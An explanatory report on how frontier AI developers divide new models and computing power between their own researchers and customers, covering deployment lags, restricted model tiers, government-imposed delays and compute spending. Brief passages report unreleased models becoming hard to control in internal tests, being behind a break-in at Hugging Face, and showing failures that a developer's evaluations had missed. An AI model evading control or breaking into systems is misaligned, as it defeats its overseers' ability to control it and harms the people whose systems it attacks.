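# Fair allocation of frontier AI models and computing power between developers and their customers

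## What do AI developers allocate, and who competes for it?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to businesses and the public. Their own engineers and researchers also use the models to write software and run experiments, and some of that work goes into building the next model. So a developer wants the same scarce resource it sells, and it has to decide who gets a new model first, who gets the version with the fewest restrictions, and whose work runs when there isn't enough computing power for everyone.

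*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development because an internally deployed model is already performing tasks and creating value. External deployment means making the model available to people outside the organization, whether to everyone or only to a selected group.

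### From training to general release

Anthropic's Mythos models make a good example of the path between the two, because the company published most of the dates.

Developers first train a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training is a long computation that adjusts these weights. In pretraining the model learns to predict text, and in post-training the developer shapes how it behaves. A system card is the long technical document that accompanies a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the training data were a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic took several snapshots of the model during training and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards. "The model" therefore refers to several versions, some of which customers never see.

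Staff use comes next. Early signs of strong capabilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it ran a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use the model widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026.

The best reason to give employees access first is that their use is partly a test of the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed, and paused access. It then built new evaluations and added monitoring. Later users benefit from this kind of early access. But employees who are testing a model are usually also getting work done with it, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

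Anthropic gave selected outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after its own staff got it. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic decided against general release and offered it to organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's terms allowed these organizations to use the model only for cybersecurity. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the program, called Project Glasswing, includes Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 others.

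Mythos Preview never went on general sale. On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Both have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Even with Fable 5, some customers had access before the public, including the payments company Stripe. Anthropic repeated the two-name release with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November.

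The order of access can change after launch, and the developer does not always control it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company had to suspend access to both models for a time, and it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations only after the US government approved.

A developer may also decide not to release a model publicly. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

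### What it takes to run a model

Inference is the computation a trained model uses to turn a question into an answer, or an instruction into a series of actions. Every answer requires some inference, and a long task by an AI agent requires a great deal. Compute is the capacity for both training and inference. In practice, it means specialized chips in data centers and the electricity to run them.

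Most business customers use a model through the developer's API, an interface that lets their software send requests over the internet and receive answers, without direct access to the chips or the weights. The developer charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens received, so a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer cost 20 cents.

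Kwon and Casper describe this kind of outside access as tiered, metered and logged. Employees can have much more access, and may be able to change a model's standing instructions, connect it to the company's private code, or let it start training runs. Companies also often use "helpful only" versions in their own research, because a model that never refuses is more useful there.

Employees and customers use the same kind of hardware. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that frontier developers give their staff massive clusters of chips both to train models and to serve them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, its researchers want 700, and its customers need 600 at the busiest hour. Demand at that hour exceeds supply by 300 chips, so someone at the company decides whose work has to wait.

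### Time, capability and capacity

It helps to keep three things apart here, because a developer can be generous with one and stingy with another.

Developers allocate time by deciding who gets a model first. The deployment lag is the period between a model's first substantial internal use and its availability to customers. For Mythos Preview's first partners, the lag was six weeks, from February 24 to April 7. Ordinary customers never got that model, only a successor, so their lag has no end date.

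Developers allocate capability by deciding which version of a model each customer gets. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights and became available on the same day at the same price. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The restriction therefore hardly mattered to most customers, but it affected biologists more because Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model.

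Allocating capacity means deciding whose requests run when compute is short. Businesses that paid by use got full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Monthly subscribers got it at no extra cost until June 22. After that they were to buy credits, and Anthropic would extend the period or restore the model to their plans only if capacity allowed. Developers can also allocate capacity less visibly, through price. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Mythos 5.2 at $16 and $80 per million tokens, twice the standard rate, so customers can pay more to wait less.

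A developer can copy a model onto another thousand machines without making it work any worse for existing users. Compute is different, because a chip running a researcher's experiment can't serve a customer at the same time. Customers who lack capacity may therefore be facing a real shortage, but if they lack the model, or the full version of it, the developer has chosen to hold it back. That choice can be a good one. Anthropic, for example, worried about what attackers would do with Mythos Preview.

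This distinction is blurred for two reasons. First, copying a model leaves the original intact but can destroy the advantage of being the only one to have it. Stix and colleagues argue that this gives a company in a winner-takes-all race reason to keep its best systems away from competitors. Second, running a copy takes chips, so every release adds to the demand for compute. A developer that could not serve a new model to millions of people might hold it back for that reason alone, and to outsiders the delay would look much like caution.

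### The claimants

The table sets out the access that Anthropic described when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

| Claimant | Access around the launch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Mythos 5, already in extensive use before release |
| Project Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, with cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Selected life scientists | Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, through a program due to open within weeks |
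| Businesses paying by use | Fable 5, in full from the first day |
| Subscribers | Fable 5 until June 22, then with paid credits until capacity allowed more |
| Customers building rival frontier models | Fable 5, without its help on that work |
| Outside evaluators | Test versions, some without training against harmful answers |

A developer's researchers have the strongest claim on compute, at least in their own view, because there would be no next model without their experiments. They also usually get to use new models first, though not for every purpose. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

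The developer's own products and ventures also compete for access. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, but outside security teams must apply and pass vetting to use that model directly. The advantage is clearer in drug design. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of the process about tenfold. It also reported that nine of the 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong drug candidates, which it was still investigating. A drug company with only Fable 5 could not have done the same work with it that day. Anthropic restricted access because of the risk of biological weapons, which is a serious reason, but the restriction still left its own scientists ahead of outside scientists in the same field.

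Paying customers want access to a good model soon, with enough capacity to run a business on it. Their priorities also differ. For example, a bank that has built its software on a developer's API cares more about steady service than a hobbyist does.

Some customers are also rivals. Google trains the competing Gemini models, yet it was among the first outsiders to get Mythos Preview, though only for cybersecurity. Rivals get less access for other kinds of work. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and with Fable 5 the company began enforcing this through a classifier meant to detect work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own. The rule also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell from it which motive mattered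 more.

Customers can at least see when this happens. Anthropic's apps notify the user when an older model has answered, and the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. The safeguard against rival development worked differently at launch, but Anthropic changed it to match the others two days later.

Outside researchers want access to study the models, check the developer's safety findings or do their own scientific research. A few evaluators, such as the research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the June model for Anthropic. They work by invitation, and early access for testing differs from access for one's own research.

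Unlike the other groups in this list, most members of the public are not seeking access, but they have a stake in who gets it. They use the software that Glasswing partners repair, and they would suffer if a dangerous model reached people who would misuse it.

### Who owes what to whom

A party has a conflict of interest when it owes a duty to others and has an interest that could lead it to fail in that duty. An executor who sells a dead person's house to herself has a conflict of interest, because she owes the heirs a fair price but gains from a low one. The conflict exists even if she pays a fair price. A baker who takes the best loaf home has no such conflict, because his customers can demand only the bread they pay for.

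The executor has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Trustees and lawyers have this duty too, but ordinary sellers do not. Sellers must keep their contracts and tell the truth about their goods, and otherwise they may act in their own interest.

Asset managers, who invest other people's money, have such a duty and face a problem like the AI developer's. One firm may trade for a pension fund, several mutual funds and a few wealthy families, and sometimes for an account that holds its own money or its employees'. Often the firm wants to buy the same investment for several accounts at once. If it wants 100,000 shares in total and can buy only 40,000 at a good price, it has to decide which accounts get them. It may earn higher fees from one client than from another, and it keeps all the profit on its own account, so it has a constant incentive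 to favor some accounts over others. Securities regulators have written detailed rules about this and have punished firms that broke them.

A developer with a new model and too few chips also has to divide something valuable between itself and others. But its customers have bought a service, not entrusted it with their savings, so it may be closer to the baker than to the executor. What, if anything, does an AI developer owe the parties it serves after itself?

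## How far ahead of customers are developers' internal models?

A developer's obligations to its customers matter more if its internal models are far ahead of theirs. Customers lose little if Anthropic's staff get a slightly better model a few weeks early, but they lose more if the staff's model stays a generation ahead, because they then depend on, and sometimes compete with, a company whose best tools they can't buy. Outsiders can rarely test unreleased models, so the evidence is mostly insiders' accounts, results that staff obtained with those models, and a few dates.

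### What insiders say and what the models have done

The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones comes from Mills's Axios article of November 24, 2026. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills adds that the models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

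Two dozen sources is a lot for one news story, and neither company disputed the claim in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. But the article contains no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean anything from a solid upgrade to a different class of model. The sources also had little reason to play down what the models can do, because they were explaining why they thought the models too dangerous to release.

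Results are better evidence because outsiders can check them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

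These results show the minimum that the internal models can do, but not how far ahead of public models they are. Measuring that gap would require giving a public model the same problem, with as much compute and an equally good mathematician guiding it.

An impressive internal result can also come from a model that customers are about to get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the new model did in testing before its release. It solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours it formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Customers got the model on November 9, so anyone who had heard about these results in October might have overestimated how far ahead of them Anthropic was.

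The research group METR has had the closest outside look at a developer's internal models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. This estimate measures how fast the models were improving, not how far the internal models were ahead of those available to customers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

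There is limited evidence on how much early access helps those who have it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff began using in February, made them four times as productive on average. This figure describes employees' gain from using the model, not their advantage over customers using the best public model. Employees can also misjudge such gains. In the first weeks, some credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but those claims did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them, according to its system card, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

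### How long customers wait

The deployment lag should be easier to establish than the capability gap, since it requires only the dates when internal use began and when the model was released. Developers always publish the release date but rarely the date internal use began. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects what several system cards disclose about use before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes staff using several snapshots during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on." The card for Opus 4.7 mentions substantial internal use, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 refers to internal use of a nearly final version. None of these passages includes the date internal use began.

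The table covers some of the main releases of 2025 and 2026. Where the release date is unclear from the announcement, the table gives the date of the system card.

| Model | First staff use | First outside access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | During late training, date unknown | Early 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, selected organizations only | 42 days |
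| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release, date unknown | Mid-April 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release, date unknown | By June 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before release, date unknown | June 9, 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | June 26, 2026, about 20 customers | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | July 24, 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Before release, date unknown | September 1, 2026 | Unknown, probably under about three months |
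| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Before release, date unknown | November 9, 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude version used for the Riemann proof | By November 2026 | None by November 24, 2026 | Still running |

Only one row has both dates, and its 42 days shouldn't be treated as typical, because it belongs to an unusual model that Anthropic held back over its hacking ability. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the usual period of internal use at "weeks or months," which is about as precise as the public record allows. In the best-known older case, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to Pistillo.

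Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, meaning its training data run up to that month. The company published the model's system card on September 1, so its staff can hardly have used the finished model for more than about three months before then, though they may have used earlier snapshots for longer.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had access to various models before release. The developer must have had a working model for at least that long, so each entry is a minimum for the developer's lead over its customers. But an AI model did most of the compiling, with a person spot-checking it, and for many models nobody has disclosed how long the testing took.

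A long lag also matters less when customers can already use a model that is at least as capable overall. Anthropic, for example, judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale.

The lag is hardest to interpret when the developer never releases the model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. One participant thought a company might keep its largest model and sell a distilled version, which is a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate it. Customers would still get new products regularly, and the table would show ordinary launch dates, even though the company had never released its best model. Twenty interviews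 can't establish how likely companies are to withhold their best models, but they show that people in the field consider it a normal business decision.

### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic currently releases the same model to everyone on the same day, but with different restrictions. All users can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while only organizations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos directly.

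The way to qualify for the less restricted version has changed since April. Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing itself rather than admitting anyone who could pay, and said it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In June, it explained that a successful attack on the code of any of the partners could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, about 150 organizations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*.

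Anthropic selected partners by how much damage an attacker could do through their software. This is a sensible way to get vulnerabilities fixed before attackers find them. It also favors large technology companies, which have the most users to protect, without considering what a hospital or a university might have done with the model.

Since version 5.1, organizations have been able to apply. Anthropic began with a verification program for the life sciences, and by version 5.2 it was also running one for cybersecurity. Applicants need a beneficial use and must pass vetting, but they don't have to run software that millions of people depend on. Anthropic has also loosened Fable's restrictions somewhat. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, and at launch its safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had.

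Anthropic's staff use each model before anyone else does. For most customers, that head start is the main difference. For biologists, security researchers and customers doing AI research, Fable is also a weaker tool, and that gap remains after release.

### When the government sets the date

In June 2026 the US government controlled part of customers' wait for new models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that early that month President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the framework when they first intervened.

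The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline altogether. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* dates the suspension to June 12, three days after the launch.

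On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default and that it expected broader availability in the coming weeks. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

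Officials had some reason to worry, since Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had frightened people by describing a cyberweapon, but that the description had "some truth to it." But Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law or oversight governing them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

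Anthropic later restored Fable 5. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that by July 20 Anthropic had included the model in its more expensive subscriptions, with usage limits about half as high as usual.

Any judgment about a developer's fairness has to exclude the delay that the government added, which was about two weeks for Mythos 5's partners and longer for Fable 5's customers. But the developer can still benefit from that delay. The order reportedly concerned foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff would have been free to keep working with models that no customer could reach.

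The wait can also depend on where a customer lives. Companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, which led GovAI to study 375 model releases between 2018 and May 2026 in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The table gives a single lag for each model, so it doesn't show these differences.

### What a lag is worth when progress speeds up

How far a three-month lag puts customers behind depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* days, and that customers get each model *L* days after the developer's staff do. In that time capability doubles *L*/*d* times, so the staff's model is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

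If customers get a model 90 days after the developer's staff do, and capability doubles every 180 days, the lag contains half a doubling and the staff are ahead by a factor of 1.4. If capability doubles every 60 days, the same lag contains one and a half doublings and the factor is 2.8. The developer would have to cut the lag to 30 days to bring the factor back to 1.4.

The formula requires a quantity that doubles. One candidate is the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a person. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's figure that this length has been doubling about every four months. The middle column of the next table uses that rate.

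| Lag | Doubling every 180 days | Every 120 days | Every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (staff use of Mythos Preview to first partners) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 105 days (staff use of Mythos Preview to launch of Fable 5) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

If the customers' model can handle a four-hour task, a factor of 1.4 means that the staff's model can handle one of nearly six hours. A factor of 2.8 means more than 11 hours, so staff could hand over more than a full day's work while customers could hand over half a day's.

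METR's estimate suggests a shift toward the right-hand column. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, a 90-day lag now contains as much progress as 180 days used to. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4 times the old pace, a 90-day lag would contain as much progress as 126 days used to.

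The calculation treats capability as one quantity, although a model can improve greatly at mathematics and barely at writing. It also assumes that twice the task length is worth roughly twice as much, which is false for a customer who only wants emails summarized. Finally, it assumes that the lag stays fixed as progress speeds up, although competition might shorten it or longer safety testing might extend it.

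The least realistic assumption is that progress is smooth. Models arrive one at a time, so customers either have the same model as the staff or are a whole model behind. Faster progress therefore also hurts customers by increasing the share of time they spend behind. Anthropic released a new Fable on June 9, September 1 and November 9, intervals of 84 and 69 days. If staff got each of the later two models 42 days before customers did, they had a newer model than customers for half of the first interval and about 61% of the second. If a new model came out every 42 days with the same lag, customers would always be a model behind.

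When progress comes in jumps, customers can also be far behind even if they wait only a short time. The essay *over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made that much progress in the two months leading to Mythos Preview. If so, employees in March were six weeks ahead of customers by the calendar, but more than eight months ahead at the old rate of progress. That is one writer's reading of one unusual release, but it shows why reports should give a lag together with some measure of how much better the new model is.

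### The case that the gap is small

Some well-informed outsiders think this overstates a modest head start. In *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck estimates that a job inside a frontier company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

His main reason is competition. He argues that a developer that holds back a finished model now risks losing customers to a rival, so companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them. He counts seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release, and ten months during which OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret, but OpenAI had a commanding lead then. Even with Mythos Preview, outsiders could read the test results little more than a month after staff began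 using it.

Competition also protects customers directly. A business waiting for Anthropic's next model can use OpenAI's or Google's instead, and is behind only if every developer is holding back a better model.

Buck's account is reasonable for ordinary releases, and it fits the limited evidence on lags. But he estimates what insiders know, and explicitly leaves out the advantage of using the newest models to speed up one's own research. People outside Glasswing could read Mythos Preview's test scores in April, but they could not use the model to find software flaws. Buck also wrote before the Axios report, when Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview.

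Buck expects competition to shrink the gap in the near term but doubts that it will stay small. He thinks the gap could widen again if one company pulls ahead because its models are speeding up its own research. That company would feel less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for its own use. Competition also may not shorten a wait that a developer imposes for safety. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

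## How is limited computing power divided between research and customers?

A developer can release a model promptly but lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it. The size of the shortage depends partly on how much computing power the developer keeps for its own work. Developers say little about that, but when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to tell investors some of what it had kept private.

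### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce the models that go on sale. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another.

Employees also run finished models for their own work. This internal inference is hard to classify because it can be research, as when an engineer asks a model to repair training code, or part of running the business, as when a colleague uses the same model to answer customers' complaints. On the customers' side, the developer's own chat apps and coding tools share capacity with the businesses that use the API.

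*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to choose which work runs on which chips across its cloud suppliers. A company with such a system can probably change the split between research and customers from one week to the next, so even an accurate annual figure would not show how the split varied during the year.

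Customers can't work out the split from their own experience, because a slow answer or an error message could come from a large experiment, a rush of other customers or a broken machine. Analysts can't tell much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). The range is wide because Google also rents chips to other companies and uses them in its other products, and Epoch AI doesn't know how many go to each.

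### What the figures show

The most detailed public estimate covers OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024. Epoch AI based it on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors and that journalists had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the cost of research compute over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a period of two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Training and research together then come to about $5 billion, or 74% of the total.

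The doubling is a guess, but the share would still be 69% without it. Two other weaknesses matter more. The documents dated from September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter. They also presumably left out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including it would raise the customers' share.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose other figures are consistent with this. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Epoch AI separately cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development in 2025, which is 53% of $17 billion. OpenAI's research budget nearly doubled even though research's share of compute fell.

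Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development and an estimated share of less than a third to serve customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It became public on October 26 and lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

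| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

A second figure from the filing supports the Anthropic row. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in those six months. If all of that was for compute, it was 27% of the compute bill. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but that is more than the entire compute bill, so it must include other costs.

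These figures leave out most of what a customer would want to know. They don't divide research compute into training, experiments and employees' own use of Claude, so readers can't tell how much capacity internal deployment takes. Each figure covers six months, which is too long to show shortages at busy hours. The figures also don't show whose work stops when capacity runs short.

These figures are also in dollars, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of compute. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) notes that this included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic evidently needed chips quickly enough to pay extra for them, but the total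 doesn't show whether they went to customers or researchers.

Anthropic's filing shows that by November the company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its customers have committed to far less. Much of the revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments," according to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend for several years.

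### Does demand decide the split?

A developer may not fully control the split if it has to order its chips long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute.

Amodei described a hypothetical company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to training, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. It has to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research and the company may lose money. If demand is higher, "research gets squeezed" and profits rise. Amodei said the company may have a target for the split, but demand determines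 the result.

On this account, customers come first and researchers get what is left. Unexpected demand probably does take computing power from research, and the account fits OpenAI's move from spending 74% of its compute on research to about half as its products grew. But demand alone can't set the split. In June 2026, Anthropic was restricting subscribers' use of its best model, in a half-year when most of its compute went to research. If only demand mattered, Anthropic would have moved chips from research to customers until the restrictions were unnecessary.

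Amodei also explained why a company would reserve some computing power for research. A company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers, while one that only trained new models would have no revenue and could not raise money for the next year's compute. He expected research's share to settle between these extremes and used 50% as a round number. He said this wasn't exactly Anthropic's target and declined to give the company's own figures.

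### A small model of the trade-off

Amodei's reasoning depends on diminishing returns, which he described as logarithmic, and that is enough to build a simple model. Let *x* be the share of compute that goes to research, so that customers get 1 − *x*. Suppose that the developer values the split at

*r* ln(*x*) + *s* ln(1 − *x*).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its input grows. For example, going from 10% of the compute to 20% is worth as much as going from 20% to 40%. The number *r* measures how much the developer gains from a given percentage increase in research compute, and *s* measures the same for compute used to serve customers.

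At the best split, moving one more chip from customers to research gains exactly as much as it loses. The gain is *r*/*x* and the loss is *s*/(1 − *x*). Setting them equal gives

*x* = *r*/(*r* + *s*).

If *r* and *s* are equal, research gets half. Patel suggested that a company expecting fast progress should give research much more than half. Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would make the training budget only 1.4 times larger. In the model, this change gains 0.34*r* and loses 0.51*s*, because the customers' share falls from 50% to 30%. The change is worthwhile only if *r* is at least one and a half times *s*.

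Now suppose that *r* doubles because research has become more valuable, while customers are worth as much as before. The best research share rises from a half to two-thirds, and customers lose a third of their capacity. This can happen even if the managers care about customers as much as they did last year and apply the same reasoning honestly and carefully.

The size of the developer's fleet of chips doesn't affect the best share, because doubling the fleet adds the same amount to the total value whatever the split. But a growing fleet can make up for a shrinking share, and the last column of the table shows how much growth that takes.

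| *r* divided by *s* | Research share | Customers' share | Fleet growth that keeps customers' capacity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 2.5 times |

Computing fleets are growing faster than this. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If capacity grew as fast as spending and *r* doubled in the same year, customers would still have about 2.7 times as much capacity as before. They might not notice the increase, because their demand also grows every year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rough estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

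The model can also be used to estimate *r* relative to *s* from an observed split. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies that *r* was about 2.8 times *s*, and its even split in 2025 implies that the two were about equal. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 imply a ratio of at least 2. These ratios assume that each company got the split it wanted, which Amodei's account gives good reason to doubt. OpenAI's implied ratio probably fell because customers became more valuable or more numerous, rather than because research became less valuable.

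The model makes two questionable simplifications. It treats research and customers as separate, although this year's research attracts next year's customers and their payments fund more research. It also always gives customers some computing power, because ln(1 − *x*) falls without limit as their share approaches zero. In reality, a developer could stop serving customers altogether if its investors kept funding it.

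### Is research compute becoming more valuable?

The best reason to expect *r* to rise is that AI is beginning to do AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the true figure is half that, Anthropic can now use chips for work that only scarce and expensive researchers could do at the start of the year.

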